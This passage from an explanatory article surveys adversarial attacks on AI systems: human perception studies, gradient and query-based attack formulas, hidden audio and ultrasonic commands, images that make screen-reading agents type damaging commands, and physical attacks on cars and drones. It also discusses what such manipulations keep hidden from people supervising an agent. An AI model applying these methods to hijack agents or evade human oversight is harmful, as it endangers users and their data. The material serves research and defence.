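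People might make more mistakes because an altered picture is noisier. To test this, the researchers turned the same perturbation upside down before adding it to the photograph. The flipped version has the same strength and almost the same statistics, but it no longer lines up with the animal's eyes and edges. It changed the answers of two test networks on fewer than 1.5% of pictures, while the unflipped version fooled them 57% to 89% of the time. If noise alone caused people's mistakes, both versions should lead to equally many.

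Veerabadran and colleagues reported that the correctly placed version caused 4 to 9 percentage points more errors. Their brief-viewing test used the same number of participants, the same budget and apparently the same pairs of classes as the 2018 experiment, and all seven of the earlier researchers worked on the later paper. The two reports almost certainly describe the same data, so they count as one piece of evidence.

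The flipped control has a weakness, because a correctly placed perturbation may cover the parts of a picture that distinguish a cat from a dog, while the flipped one misses them. When a separate group had unlimited time to tell cats from dogs, the error rates were still 13.5% and 8.9%, and Veerabadran and colleagues accept that covering may explain some of the effect. Elsayed and colleagues partly addressed this by showing a picture of something else, such as an aeroplane, altered towards "dog" with slightly larger changes allowed, and offering only "cat" and "dog" as answers. Neither answer was correct, so the perturbation could not be covering up evidence for the right one, but people still chose the targeted class more than half the time.

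### Which omelette looks more like a cat?

Veerabadran and colleagues then tested smaller changes, with budgets of 2, 4, 8 and 16, and no time limit. In three experiments, with 389, 396 and 389 participants, people saw two altered copies of the same photograph and chose one. Both copies showed the same object equally clearly, so participants could not base their choice on the object itself.

One experiment showed people two copies of a cat picture, one altered to make networks more likely to classify it as a cat and the other altered to make them less likely to. People chose the first copy 3 to 5 percentage points more often than chance. This could happen if the alterations merely sharpened one cat and blurred the other. Another experiment altered a photograph towards a different class and compared it with a copy carrying the mirror image of the same perturbation. People chose the unmirrored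 version 5 to 7 points more often than chance, but it also looked more distorted. A follow-up test indicated that people were not choosing it because of the distortion.

The remaining experiment is the most convincing. The researchers altered one copy towards, say, "cat" and the other towards "truck". In some rounds they asked which copy was more like a cat, and in others which was more like a truck. Sharpness or distortion alone can't explain why the answers changed with the question. The shift was again 5 to 7 points.

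These figures are averages over the four budgets. At a budget of 2, people in the cat-and-truck experiment chose the predicted picture 52% of the time. A network that had played no part in designing the pictures did so 85.3% of the time. For a rough comparison, suppose an observer senses the pattern on a share *s* of trials and guesses on the rest. The observer then makes the predicted choice on (1 + *s*)/2 of trials, which gives *s* = 4% for people and about 71% for the network.

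Even that comparison overstates how close people came to being fooled. Someone who picks the left-hand omelette as the more cat-like one still sees an omelette. Elsayed and Mozer report that participants typically felt their choices were arbitrary. When participants had to classify a single altered picture, they made few mistakes even at a budget of 16. The forced comparison can reveal an effect because both pictures show the same object, so the object can't decide the answer as it normally would. Even then, detecting the effect takes hundreds of people. A network misclassifies a single picture without any such comparison. A supervisor who looks at the picture to check what an agent is doing will still recognise the omelette.

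The bias does support the idea that these patterns carry some information about real objects. Its size also depends on which network was used to make the attack. Transformers, which compare distant parts of a picture directly, produced alterations with more structure along edges than convolutional networks did, which scan for local patterns. People comparing the two kinds of picture tended to choose the transformer's as more like the target.

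### Fooling a robust model

The effect on people becomes much larger when the attacker designs the change with an adversarially trained network. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) showed altered pictures to people for 200 milliseconds and asked them to choose among nine animal categories. Changes designed with a standard network barely affected the answers. Changes of the same size designed with an adversarially trained version moved about 90% of answers away from the original category. When the researchers aimed for a particular category, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. The disruption varied little across viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds.

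These changes are small only by a generous standard. Each picture was made of 150,528 numbers, and the total change (the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes) could be at most 30. On the usual scale from 0 to 1, that allows an average change of up to 30/√150,528, or about 0.077 per number. This is about 20 levels on the 0–255 scale, more than the largest change in the experiments without a time limit.

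Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019) point out in *Controversial stimuli* that after a large change to a picture, people and the model may agree about what it now shows. The attack has then failed, because the picture has become a valid example of another class. If a picture of a dog gains so many frog-like features that most people call it a frog, an attacker who needs people to see a dog can't use it. In *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes*, McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025) found something similar in networks fitted to brain scans. Changes designed with robust models carried recognisable meaning, though they did not test those changes on people's brains.

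Training a model to resist faint patterns pushes attackers towards changes that people can interpret. Some deception is still possible, because Gaziv and colleagues found that a change typically had to be about twice as large to disrupt people as much as it disrupted another robust network.

### Images and sounds that only the network recognises

An adversarial example usually changes a model's answer but not people's. The opposite experiment changes the stimulus while keeping the model's response fixed. In the study of human vision, metamers are physically different stimuli that people can't tell apart, such as two mixtures of light that look like the same yellow. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues made the equivalent for machines, different stimuli that produce the same response in a model, in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (2023).

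Researchers fed a natural picture into a network and recorded the activity at one of its stages. Starting from random noise, they then adjusted the pixels until the new image produced nearly the same activity there. All later stages then respond nearly the same way, so the network gives both pictures the same label. Matching the activity is a stricter requirement than the one in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026), the geometric work on perceptual manifolds, where an image only had to receive a given label with high confidence.

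If a network ignored only the differences that people ignore, people should recognise its metamers, the inputs it treats as equivalent to a given picture or sound. In each experiment, about 20 people sorted picture metamers into 16 categories. For all ten standard vision networks, people recognised metamers from the early stages well, but their accuracy fell close to chance for those from the latest stages, many of which looked like noise. Results were similar for two speech-recognition networks when people tried to identify a word from a list of 793, and the late-stage metamers sounded like noise.

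Training on pictures that discourage reliance on texture made no difference, so texture bias doesn't explain the result. Adversarial training made the metamers easier to recognise, but many from the networks' late stages remained unrecognisable. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the more robust ones did not reliably have more recognisable metamers.

Metamers show that a network can recognise a familiar object or word where people detect neither. They are less useful to a deceiver as a disguise, because people would notice a burst of static. They also tend to be specific to one network. Other networks also failed to recognise most of the metamers that people failed to recognise.

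### Pictures on which robust models disagree

If two models give different answers about the same picture, a person's answer can't agree with both. Golan and colleagues used this to compare models of human vision. They started from noise and searched for an image *x* that one model, A, confidently assigns to class *a* while another, B, confidently assigns it to class *b*. In its simplest form, the search maximises

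min { P_A(*a* | *x*), P_B(*b* | *x*) },

the smaller of the two probabilities, so it succeeds only if both models are confident. Thirty people rated 720 such images of digits, along with 100 ordinary ones. When both models were ordinary classifiers, the images usually meant nothing to people, which counts against both. The closest match to human judgements came from a model that learns what each digit looks like instead of only learning to tell the digits apart.

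Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) applied the method to larger pictures and robust models in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*. To avoid meaningless static, they searched over the inputs of an image generator, so that every picture contained something like an object. They used four adversarially trained classifiers and eight classes, including lion, race car and container ship. They made three pictures for each combination of the six classifier pairs and 56 ordered class pairs, or 1,008 in total. Sixty people took part, with ten judging each picture. They chose between the two classes that the classifiers favoured, with no time limit.

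The four classifiers agreed with people's choices 51.3%, 50.8%, 49.3% and 48.6% of the time, while the majority view of the other participants predicted the same choices with 85.0% to 86.8% accuracy. The study's design guarantees part of this gap. The two classifiers compared on each picture favour opposite answers, and the participant must pick one of those answers, so each choice matches exactly one classifier. The pair's average agreement is therefore 50% whatever people choose. Each classifier appeared in the same number of pictures, so the average of the four scores is also fixed at 50%.

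Under this design, the four scores can still vary around that average. When Reznik and colleagues simulated people whose choices followed one classifier's probabilities, that classifier scored about 86% and the others scored lower. The real scores therefore show that none of the four was clearly more humanlike than the others, but they can't show how far the group as a whole is from people. The same constraint applies to the pictures on which all ten participants agreed, where the classifiers scored between 45.3% and 54.5%.

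Better evidence comes from 17 other robust classifiers that the researchers did not use to make or select the pictures, so the study's design did not force their average to 50%. On average, these classifiers agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time, while two participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time, a difference of 14 percentage points (95% interval 11.9 to 16.0). The best of the 17 reached 73.2%, and Reznik and colleagues found no sign that more robust models agreed with people more often.

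The researchers searched for pictures that robust classifiers disagree on, so the 67.3% figure is not a general rate of agreement. The 17 outside models are of the same broad type, and those pictures are probably unusually hard for them. Nobody has searched in the same way for pictures that particular people disagree on, and Reznik and colleagues acknowledge that individuals might have similar weak points.

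This result is compatible with the large effects that Gaziv and colleagues found. Adversarial training controls a model's answers only within a small distance of its training pictures. Robust models can share some of people's sensitivities to small changes and still differ from people, when the changes are larger, on where a lion becomes a race car.

### What a deceiver can keep from people

Faint changes are the most likely to go completely unnoticed. At a budget of 2, people still name the original object, and only a forced comparison reveals that they sense anything. But Zhou and Firestone note that even a small rotation or rescaling usually removes the effect of the faintest patterns. Such patterns are therefore more reliable for a deceiver who controls the digital file than for one whose picture has to pass through a camera.

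Some attackers drop the limit on pixel changes and try to make larger changes look natural, for example by recolouring a wall or redrawing part of a scene with an image generator. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) tested six such attacks on 346 people. Each participant rated 50 untouched and 50 altered photographs on a five-point scale from "definitely modified" to "definitely real". None of the six attacks produced pictures that passed as unmodified. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that accepts images, consistently detected the alterations from only four of the six attacks, so an attacker can't rely on a model to check whether people will notice.

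People can't tell from most visible patterns what the machine will report, and looking helps only a little even if they suspect an attack. Zhou and Firestone suggest that a person who sees odd marks on a speed-limit sign could narrow down the possible misreadings, because there are a limited number of speed limits. Their closest experiment, which used altered digits, gives little support for this. People identified the machine's answer 16% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing.

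Participants in all these studies were also looking at the pictures because researchers had asked them to. Those in the study by Fazlija and colleagues had seen examples of altered photographs and knew they were looking for more. A person supervising an agent while doing other work would probably notice less, and might mistake a strange texture for dirt, decoration or a poor-quality image.

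## How is an image or sound built so that only the model misreads it?

An attacker finds an adversarial pattern by computer search. They specify the output they want from the model, set a limit on how much the input may change, and search for the change that comes closest to producing that output. With some adjustments, the same search can make altered photographs, static that a classifier labels with high confidence, recordings with hidden commands, and pictures that redirect an agent reading a screen.

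### The search when the attacker has the model

A network's designers train it with a loss, a number that is high when the network's output is wrong. Training lowers the loss by adjusting the network's parameters. The attacker leaves the parameters alone and adjusts the picture. If *x* is the original image, δ the change and *t* the class the attacker wants, the problem, as *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) sets it out, is to

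minimise L(*x* + δ, *t*), subject to | δᵢ | ≤ ε for every pixel value *i*,

with all pixel values staying in their normal range. In an untargeted attack, the attacker instead maximises the loss for the correct class.

To solve this, the attacker needs the gradient, a list of slopes that give how fast the loss rises as each pixel value rises. The software that trains networks can calculate all these slopes in a single pass. The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, keeps only the sign of each slope and moves every pixel value by the whole budget in the helpful direction:

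*x*′ = *x* − ε · sign( ∇ₓ L(*x*, *t*) ).

After this one step, a network misclassified 87% of small colour photographs, with an average confidence of 97% in its wrong answers. The same method produced the panda image that a network labelled "gibbon". Elsayed and colleagues point out that the change to that picture was too small to save in a standard 8-bit PNG file, so an attacker who has to deliver a file must make a somewhat larger change.

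*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) stresses that the designers of the one-step method wanted speed and did not try to find the smallest change that works. The slopes describe the network only close to the starting picture, and a network has many bends. A refinement by Alexey Kurakin and colleagues takes several smaller steps of size α, recalculates the slopes after each one, and pulls back any pixel value that has left the budget:

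*x*ₖ₊₁ = Π( *x*ₖ − α · sign( ∇ₓ L(*x*ₖ, *t*) ) ).

Here Π stands for the projection, which replaces each forbidden value with the nearest allowed one. Researchers call this method projected gradient descent.

A made-up image of four grey pixels, with values 100, 50, 200 and 150, shows the difference. Suppose a model knows only "bear" and "truck", and *dᵢ* is the change to pixel *i*. The model's score for "truck" is

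*s* = −2.4 + 0.5*d*₁ − 0.4*d*₂ + 0.3*d*₃ − 0.2*d*₄ − max(0, *d*₃ − 1),

and the probability of "truck" is 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)). The last term is a bend. Brightening the third pixel by one level raises the score, but brightening it further lowers the score. The budget is 3.

| | Pixel values | Score | Probability of "truck" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 100, 50, 200, 150 | −2.4 | 8% |
| Single step of 3 | 103, 47, 203, 147 | −0.2 | 45% |
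| First of two steps of 2 | 102, 48, 202, 148 | −0.6 | 35% |
| Second step, after projection | 103, 47, 200, 147 | 0.9 | 71% |

At the start, the slopes show that the attacker should raise pixels 1 and 3 and lower pixels 2 and 4. The single large step makes these changes but overshoots the bend at pixel 3, so the model still labels the image "bear". The first smaller step also overshoots, but the attacker then recalculates the slopes and finds that pixel 3 must be lowered. The second step returns pixel 3 to 200. That step would also move the other pixels 4 levels from their original values, so the projection brings them back to 3 levels away. The model now labels the image "truck". Smaller steps would do slightly better, because the best value for pixel 3 is 201.

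In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran the repeated search on real networks, starting from 100,000 random points within the budget around each of several pictures. The runs for a given picture ended at nearly the same loss, but the altered pictures were far apart from one another. A photograph therefore has many different adversarial versions of about equal strength, and a defender gains little by learning to block one of them. Mądry and colleagues conjecture that no other gradient-based attack will do much better, but they accept that there may be rare, stronger examples that such searches don't find.

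### Searching by asking questions

An attacker who can only query the model can estimate the slopes from its outputs. In the four-pixel example, raising the first pixel by one level increases the probability of "truck" from 8.3% to 13.0%, while raising the second pixel lowers it to 5.7%. The attacker can find the signs of all four slopes with five queries, one for the original image and one for each pixel.

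Testing every value of a full-sized photograph in this way would take far too many queries. The attacker can instead add a random pattern *v* to the whole picture, subtract it from another copy, and compare the probabilities F that the model returns:

slope along *v* ≈ ( F(*x* + *hv*) − F(*x* − *hv*) ) / 2*h*,

where *h* is a small number. Averaging the results for a number of patterns gives a rough gradient. If the model returns only a label, the attacker can work backwards from a picture that already has the wrong label, moving it towards the original photograph for as long as the wrong label survives.

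### Building on stand-in models

An attacker who can't query the target has to rely on transfer. Early results were modest. When Goodfellow and colleagues altered digits using a second, adversarially trained network, their original network misread 40.9% of them, less than half its error rate on digits altered using the original.

Using several stand-ins makes transfer more likely. The attacker minimises the average loss over *K* models,

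(1/*K*) Σ Lₖ(*x* + δ, *t*),

and a change that has to work on all of them can't depend much on the quirks of one. Elsayed and colleagues cite a finding that an image optimised to fool five models is more likely to fool an arbitrary sixth. Shared fragile features would explain this. There is a cost in concealment, because images that work on more models or from more viewpoints sometimes develop features that people can recognise. In one example, a cat altered to register as a computer acquired visibly computer-like parts.

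An attack built on a stand-in model can work better than one built on the target itself. *Adversarial Examples* (2017), a survey, describes networks that had trained on one-step attacks and resisted attacks built with their own gradients better than attacks built on other models. Their gradients near a photograph had become misleading, a problem known as gradient masking, but a stand-in's gradients can still point in a useful direction.

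Multimodal models answer in sentences, so the attacker has no fixed list of classes to aim at. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses an unrelated picture as the target instead. The attack alters a photograph until five publicly available vision models, which stand in for the model under attack, represent it in much the same way as the target. (The cloaks that artists put on their pictures rely on a similar idea.) The search begins with a coarse, blocky copy of the target and sharpens it in stages, because fine detail tends to lead the search towards features that only one model uses. It matches the activity in the stand-in models' middle layers as well as their final output.

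Wang and colleagues tested 1,000 pairs of pictures, changing each colour value by at most 16 on the 0–255 scale. They asked each commercial model to describe the altered photograph in one sentence. The attack succeeded on 92.5% of pictures with GPT-4o, 60.8% with the newer GPT-5.4, 81.3% with Gemini 2.5, 70.2% with Gemini 3.1, 69.2% with Claude 4.6 and 76.5% with Claude 4.7. Each altered picture took less than two minutes to compute. A method from 2025 succeeded on 68.1% of pictures with GPT-4o but only 23.0% with GPT-5.4, so the newer model resisted the older attack, but Wang and colleagues' better search recovered much of the loss. In a smaller test on GPT-5.4, success fell from 69% to 36% when the researchers left out the middle layers. This suggests that models with different final outputs still have much in common at earlier stages.

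These figures need some care. To decide whether each attack had worked, a language model compared the description of the altered photograph with a description of the target picture and scored their similarity from 0 to 1. It had instructions to overlook fine details, and any score above 0.5 counted as a success, so a description could pass if it named the right main subject but got the rest wrong.

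The evaluation also measured only what the models wrote. Wang and colleagues describe such changes as imperceptible, but they didn't test this on volunteers. Veerabadran and colleagues found that people can still name the original object with changes up to this size, but people might also notice something odd about the picture.

### Fooling images

An attacker can also work without an original photograph or a limit on changes to it, and search for any image *x* that maximises P(*c* | *x*), the model's probability for a chosen class *c*. The result is a fooling image, such as the abstract patterns and static that Zhou and Firestone showed to people.

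In 2015 Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune used artificial evolution to make images that only the model misreads. Their program mutated images and kept the ones that a network assigned to some class with the most confidence. It needed the network's confidence scores but not its gradients. Mutating pixels one by one produced images that looked like television static. When the program instead mutated formulas that generate regular shapes, the images had stripes, rings and repeated motifs. The network labelled many of the images with more than 99% confidence.

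CLIP, the model that matched noise to text descriptions, gives each match a score. According to *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, a real photograph typically scores about 0.3 against a general phrase such as "an image of a cat", and white noise scores about 0.25. The adjusted noise scored at least 0.6. A search engine that ranked pictures by this score would place the noise above ordinary photographs of cats. Rejecting low-scoring matches wouldn't filter out the noise, because it scores higher than the photographs.

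Unlike a slightly altered photograph, a fooling image doesn't show a normal scene, so it is more useful where no person will look or where an abstract pattern could pass for decoration.

### What people fail to hear

Recordings are also lists of numbers, so the same search works on them. Attackers conceal the result differently, because hearing has its own weaknesses. *Practical Hidden Voice Attacks against Speech and Speaker Recognition Systems* (2019) lists several. People can follow one voice in a crowded room and ignore the rest. They struggle to tell high frequencies apart and to make sense of broken-up or random sound. Loud sounds also mask quieter ones close to them in pitch and time.

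The first hidden voice commands exploited people's difficulty with broken-up sound. Their makers distorted a spoken command until it sounded like noise but kept the features a speech recogniser measures. *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding* (2018) notes that people usually couldn't understand these commands, but the noise might make an attentive listener suspicious. Also in 2018, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner altered ordinary recordings so that a network transcribed a phrase they had chosen while people heard the original speech.

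Psychoacoustic hiding uses the original sound to mask the changes. The attacker calculates how loud a change can be at each moment and frequency while the original sound still covers it, and stays below that level rather than applying one limit to every sample. A defender can counter this by discarding whatever people can't hear. *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) leaves the technique out of its comparison because earlier work had shown that simple filtering removes such changes.

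In *Disappeared Command* (2022), researchers covered hidden commands with music and asked volunteers to listen. Without the music, nobody identified the command at first, though some sensed that the noise contained a message. After several hearings, it was easy to guess. With the music, none of the ten volunteers identified it. The researchers add that attackers are bad judges of how well a command is hidden, because they know what the recording is supposed to contain and have practised on many other recordings.

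### Commands for audio-language models

Older speech recognisers only transcribed audio. Audio-language models accept sound and text together, answer questions about them, and in some products operate software. Chen and colleagues attacked 13 of these models. They assumed an attacker who can alter a recording, such as a song or a meeting, that a user will later play to the model, but who doesn't know what the user will ask.

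They therefore optimised each recording over 100 sample requests and tested it on 100 others. They also rewarded changes that drew the model's attention to the recording and away from the user's words. Some of the models round each slice of sound to the nearest entry in a fixed list of codes. A slight change to the sound either leaves the code unchanged or switches it abruptly, so there is no gradient to guide the optimisation. The researchers replaced the rounding with a smooth mixture of codes, but only when calculating the gradient.

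The researchers disguised their changes to the audio as reverberation, the faint echo of a room. Average success rates ranged from 79% to 96% across six kinds of misbehaviour, including refusing ordinary requests, passing on a fraudulent link and misusing a software tool. One older model, SpeechGPT, was much harder to control. It has only 1,000 sound codes, compared with more than 16,000 in two similar models, so an attacker probably has fewer ways to steer its output.

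Recordings built on public models also worked, though less reliably, on commercial voice services from Microsoft and Mistral. Two of the services were closely related to the public models, and success rates on them ranged from 52% to 98%, depending on the misbehaviour. A third service had the same audio component but a different language model, and success rates on it ranged from 14% to 65%.

The evidence that these recordings are inconspicuous comes from automatic measures of sound quality, not from human listeners. For speech, the change carried about 1/850 of the signal's power. This is relative to a version that already has natural reverberation added, so it leaves out the echo itself. A listener who knew the original might well notice that the altered version seems to come from a different room.

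Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) asked people about the attacks they tested in *Piggybacking on Perception*. The attacker stands near someone who is talking to a voice agent and plays a second command over the user's speech. None of the ten methods requires a search against a particular model. Some distort the command, and others speed it up or put it into a dialect or a foreign language.

The most effective method on average was an ultrasonic attack known since 2017. The attacker uses a recorded command *v*(*t*) to vary the strength of a tone too high for people to hear:

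[ 1 + *m* · *v*(*t*) ] · cos(2π*ft*),

where *f* is the tone's frequency and *m* sets how strongly the command varies it. A perfect microphone would register only ultrasound. Real microphones also produce a faint squared copy of their input, and because cos² averages ½, that copy contains

½ [ 1 + *m* · *v*(*t*) ]² = ½ + *m* · *v*(*t*) + ½ *m*² · *v*(*t*)².

The middle term is the spoken command at ordinary frequencies. It exists inside the device although nobody in the room could have heard it.

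Across 11 models, the ultrasonic command succeeded 81.6% of the time, foreign speech 72.4% and whispering 5.8%. Gemini 3 Pro was the most vulnerable, following 69.1% of the planted commands across all ten methods. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite followed only 27.0%, but it also carried out just 42% of users' own requests without an attack, compared with 93% for Gemini 3 Pro, so its apparent resistance may largely come from poor comprehension. The tests used simulated tools, and a language model helped judge the results.

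For the listening test, 20 volunteers from the researchers' own laboratory spoke to a commercial smartphone assistant while attacks took place at times they didn't know. They rarely noticed the ultrasonic commands, which succeeded about 60% of the time, but often noticed distorted ones. When commands were disguised with dialect or similar methods, people tended to hear a voice without understanding it, though anyone who speaks the dialect would understand the command.

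### Pictures that redirect an agent

An agent that works from screenshots takes in every picture on the page along with the buttons and text, so an attacker who can post one picture controls part of the agent's input. *MIP against Agent* (2025) adapts the search by forcing the change δ to be zero outside the attacker's patch. Some agents also draw numbered boxes on the screenshot to mark what they can click, and the attacker can't alter those pixels. The search therefore has to find a suitable place for the patch as well as a pattern.

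*Environmental Injection Attacks against GUI Agents in Realistic Dynamic Environments* (2025) demonstrates an attack on a copy of a music site's homepage. An agent built on UI-TARS, a public model for operating computers, had to open the first recommended playlist. It did so when the page was clean, but went to a promotional site after the researchers altered one picture among the recommendations. This single case shows that the attack is possible, but not how often it works.

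In *AgentHijack*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) placed an altered picture on web pages they controlled and gave agents harmless tasks that involved opening a terminal, a window for typed commands. The picture contained no readable instruction but was meant to make the agent type a damaging command, such as one that copies a private key or deletes a folder. They ran 120 cases on each of five public models and checked whether the model wrote the command, whether the agent's software accepted it as an action, and whether the computer changed as intended.

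| Model | Wrote the command | Software accepted it | Computer changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 89.2% | 66.7% | 55.8% |
| Aguvis-7B | 83.3% | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 70.8% | 43.3% | 14.2% |
| EvoCUA-8B | 79.2% | 50.0% | 6.7% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 100.0% | 25.0% | 0.0% |
| All five | 84.5% | 47.0% | 20.3% |

A study that measured only the text the model wrote would have ranked UI-TARS as the most vulnerable, although the attack never changed anything on its computer. Commands failed because they were malformed, the agent clicked in the wrong place, or it went back to its original task. In one successful attack, an agent ran the planted command and then continued the user's task, so the user would have received the expected result.

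The conditions favoured the attacker. Liu, Sun and colleagues built each picture using the model they were attacking, and every task already required a terminal. The picture also had to be placed exactly. In one test, it produced the command in 11 of 12 attempts at its intended position and in none of 96 attempts at eight shifted positions. A slightly different browser window could have the same effect, and a printed pattern in front of a camera has to work despite much larger changes.

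None of the three stages considers what a person would see. The picture measured 700 by 500 pixels, a large part of many screens, and each pixel could change by up to about 32 levels, the same noticeable amount that Elsayed and colleagues used. Someone watching the agent work might therefore see a grainy or oddly textured picture, but they could not tell from it that the agent was about to copy a private key.

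## Does it work on physical objects, outside the laboratory?

A pattern printed on a road sign or painted on a truck has to survive far greater changes than a picture on an agent's screen. The camera captures it from different distances and angles, in sun and shade, and adds noise and blur. Printers get colours slightly wrong. Doubling the distance leaves the pattern with a quarter of the pixels, so fine detail soon disappears. A moving car or drone also takes many pictures, and the attack may fail if the system reads just one of them correctly.

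### Averaging over many views

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, simulated these changes while building the pattern, a method they called expectation over transformation. The attacker chooses a range *T* of transformations, such as rotation, rescaling, brighter light and camera noise. The usual gradient search then looks for the altered pattern *x′* that maximises

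E over *t* in *T* of [ log P(*y* | *t*(*x′*)) − λ · *d*( *t*(*x′*), *t*(*x*) ) ],

where *t*(*x′*) is the pattern as the model receives it after transformation *t*, and P(*y* | *t*(*x′*)) is the model's probability for the attacker's class *y*. The second term replaces a fixed perturbation budget: *d* measures how different the altered version looks from the original *x*, and λ sets how much that difference counts. At each step, the program draws random transformations and averages the slopes over them, much as an attacker without access to the target averages over several stand-in models.

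The logarithm penalises a pattern that fails from even one viewpoint. Suppose one pattern gives the target class a probability of 0.99 from two viewpoints and 0.01 from a third, while another gives it 0.60 from all three. The first has the higher average probability, 0.66 against 0.60. But its average logarithm is −1.54, compared with −0.51 for the second, so the search ranks the second higher.

For a solid object, the transformation includes rendering an image of the object from a given camera position. Each pixel in the image is a weighted sum of the object's surface colours plus a constant, so the program can trace gradients back from the pixels to the surface colours and adjust those colours.

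Athalye and colleagues tested the method on a 3D-printed turtle and a 3D-printed baseball, photographing each 100 times from many viewpoints. A classifier labelled the turtle "rifle" in 82 photographs, "turtle" in two and something else in the other 16. It labelled the baseball "espresso" in 59 and recognised it in ten. The researchers also found that deceiving a classifier under a wider range of conditions generally requires a larger change to the object. Physical patterns therefore tend to be visible, and the deceiver has to rely on people dismissing them.

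### Stickers on signs and bananas

*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017) describes a stop sign with a few black and white stickers. A classifier labelled it as a different sign, chosen by the researchers, in every laboratory picture and in 84.8% of video frames from a moving vehicle. A reply that year, *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, reported that ordinary object detectors still recognised the altered signs. A classifier only has to name a sign already cropped from the picture, whereas a detector has to find it in the whole street scene.

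*Adversarial Patch* (2017) put a colourful printed sticker beside an object instead of altering the object itself. In the best-known example, the sticker makes a classifier label a banana "toaster". The sticker worked best when it was nearly upright, and it had to be larger to work on an app it was not designed for.

### Road signs and production cars

In 2019, *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* reported the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign reader, and said that it worked consistently in real driving. A broader test gave much poorer results. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested three published attacks on four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years, made by leading brands in the US. The attacks use stickers to hide a sign from the car, and the researchers built each one on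 two public detectors. They drove towards the signs at 5 mph on a rooftop car park, in sunshine, three times for each combination.

Of the 30 combinations, two worked every time and 28 never worked. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with the average of 51.6% that the original papers had reported when the attacks transferred between academic models. An attack that had transferred 89.8% of the time in its own paper failed on all four cars.

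The two averages aren't strictly comparable. Earlier studies mostly counted the video frames in which a model missed the sign, but Wang and colleagues counted the drives in which the car failed to display it. Three drives are also too few to rule out occasional success. An attack that works on 30% of drives would fail on all three about a third of the time.

The researchers suspected that a feature they call spatial memorisation was part of the explanation. They showed a sign to a stationary car for as little as one second, took it away, waited up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still acted as though the sign were there. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work at every moment when the car might detect the sign. An attack with a 90% chance of success at each of ten independent moments succeeds at all ten only 35% of the time. A fake sign needs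 to succeed only once, so even a 10% chance at each moment gives it a 65% chance overall.

Memory can't be the whole explanation, though, because the attacks fooled only one car, which had this feature, and not the car without it.

| Car and sign | Remembers a sign it has detected | Attacks that hid the sign |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Car 1, stop | No | 0 of 6 |
| Car 2, stop | Yes | 2 of 6 |
| Car 2, speed limit | Yes | 0 of 6 |
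| Car 3, speed limit | Yes | 0 of 6 |
| Car 4, speed limit | Yes | 0 of 6 |

Poor transfer to unknown models probably accounts for much of the rest.

Even a successful attack on the detector may not change how the car drives. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites work in which attacks that made more than 70% of detections fail could still have no effect on a full driving system that included tracking, planning and control. But it also cites patches on the road surface that made automated lane-keeping systems leave their lane before a driver could react.

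Many physical tests also use small copies. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) tested altered signs printed on A4 paper, much smaller than real signs, and the attack succeeded less often as the camera moved away. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization* (2026) reports success rates of 66% to 73% for a computed camouflage on a 1:18 scale model car. These rates were lower than in simulation, mainly because the simulated scenes didn't match the real ones.

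### An umbrella and three drones

Some commercial products are easier to fool. Some consumer drones follow a person by drawing a box around them in the image and flying so that the box stays the same size. In *FlyTrap*, Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) printed umbrellas with patterns that make the tracker draw its box around a small part of the umbrella. The drone then behaves as if the person were moving away, and flies closer. To restore the box's original size, it has to reduce its distance by about the same proportion as the box's width shrank. If the new box is half as wide as the old one, a drone 12 metres away would come in to about 6 metres.

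The researchers flew three commercial drones ten times each. The DJI Mini 4 Pro started 12 metres away. It came within 9 metres, the range of a net gun, on 60% of flights and within 6 metres on 30%, but never crashed. The DJI Neo and the HoverAir, lighter drones that follow at about 2 metres, crashed on 60% and 80% of flights respectively.

Only one of the umbrella patterns worked on these products. It contained a shape like a standing person, which may explain why it transferred. Patterns designed to keep shrinking the box as the drone approached did better on models the researchers had full access to, but worse on unfamiliar ones.

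In a survey of 200 people, 78.6% saw nothing abnormal in using an umbrella on a dry day, and 5.9% found the pattern suspicious. The 5.9% figure is hard to interpret because the survey showed several umbrellas, and people may have been picking the most suspicious one. Someone watching a drone fly towards an umbrella would also have more information than someone looking at a picture in a survey.

### Signs that a machine obeys

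Robots and drones that use multimodal language models can also read text in their surroundings. An attacker can put up a sign in ordinary words that the machine treats as an instruction but passers-by dismiss. This is a form of indirect prompt injection, in which instructions in the content an agent perceives override those of its user.

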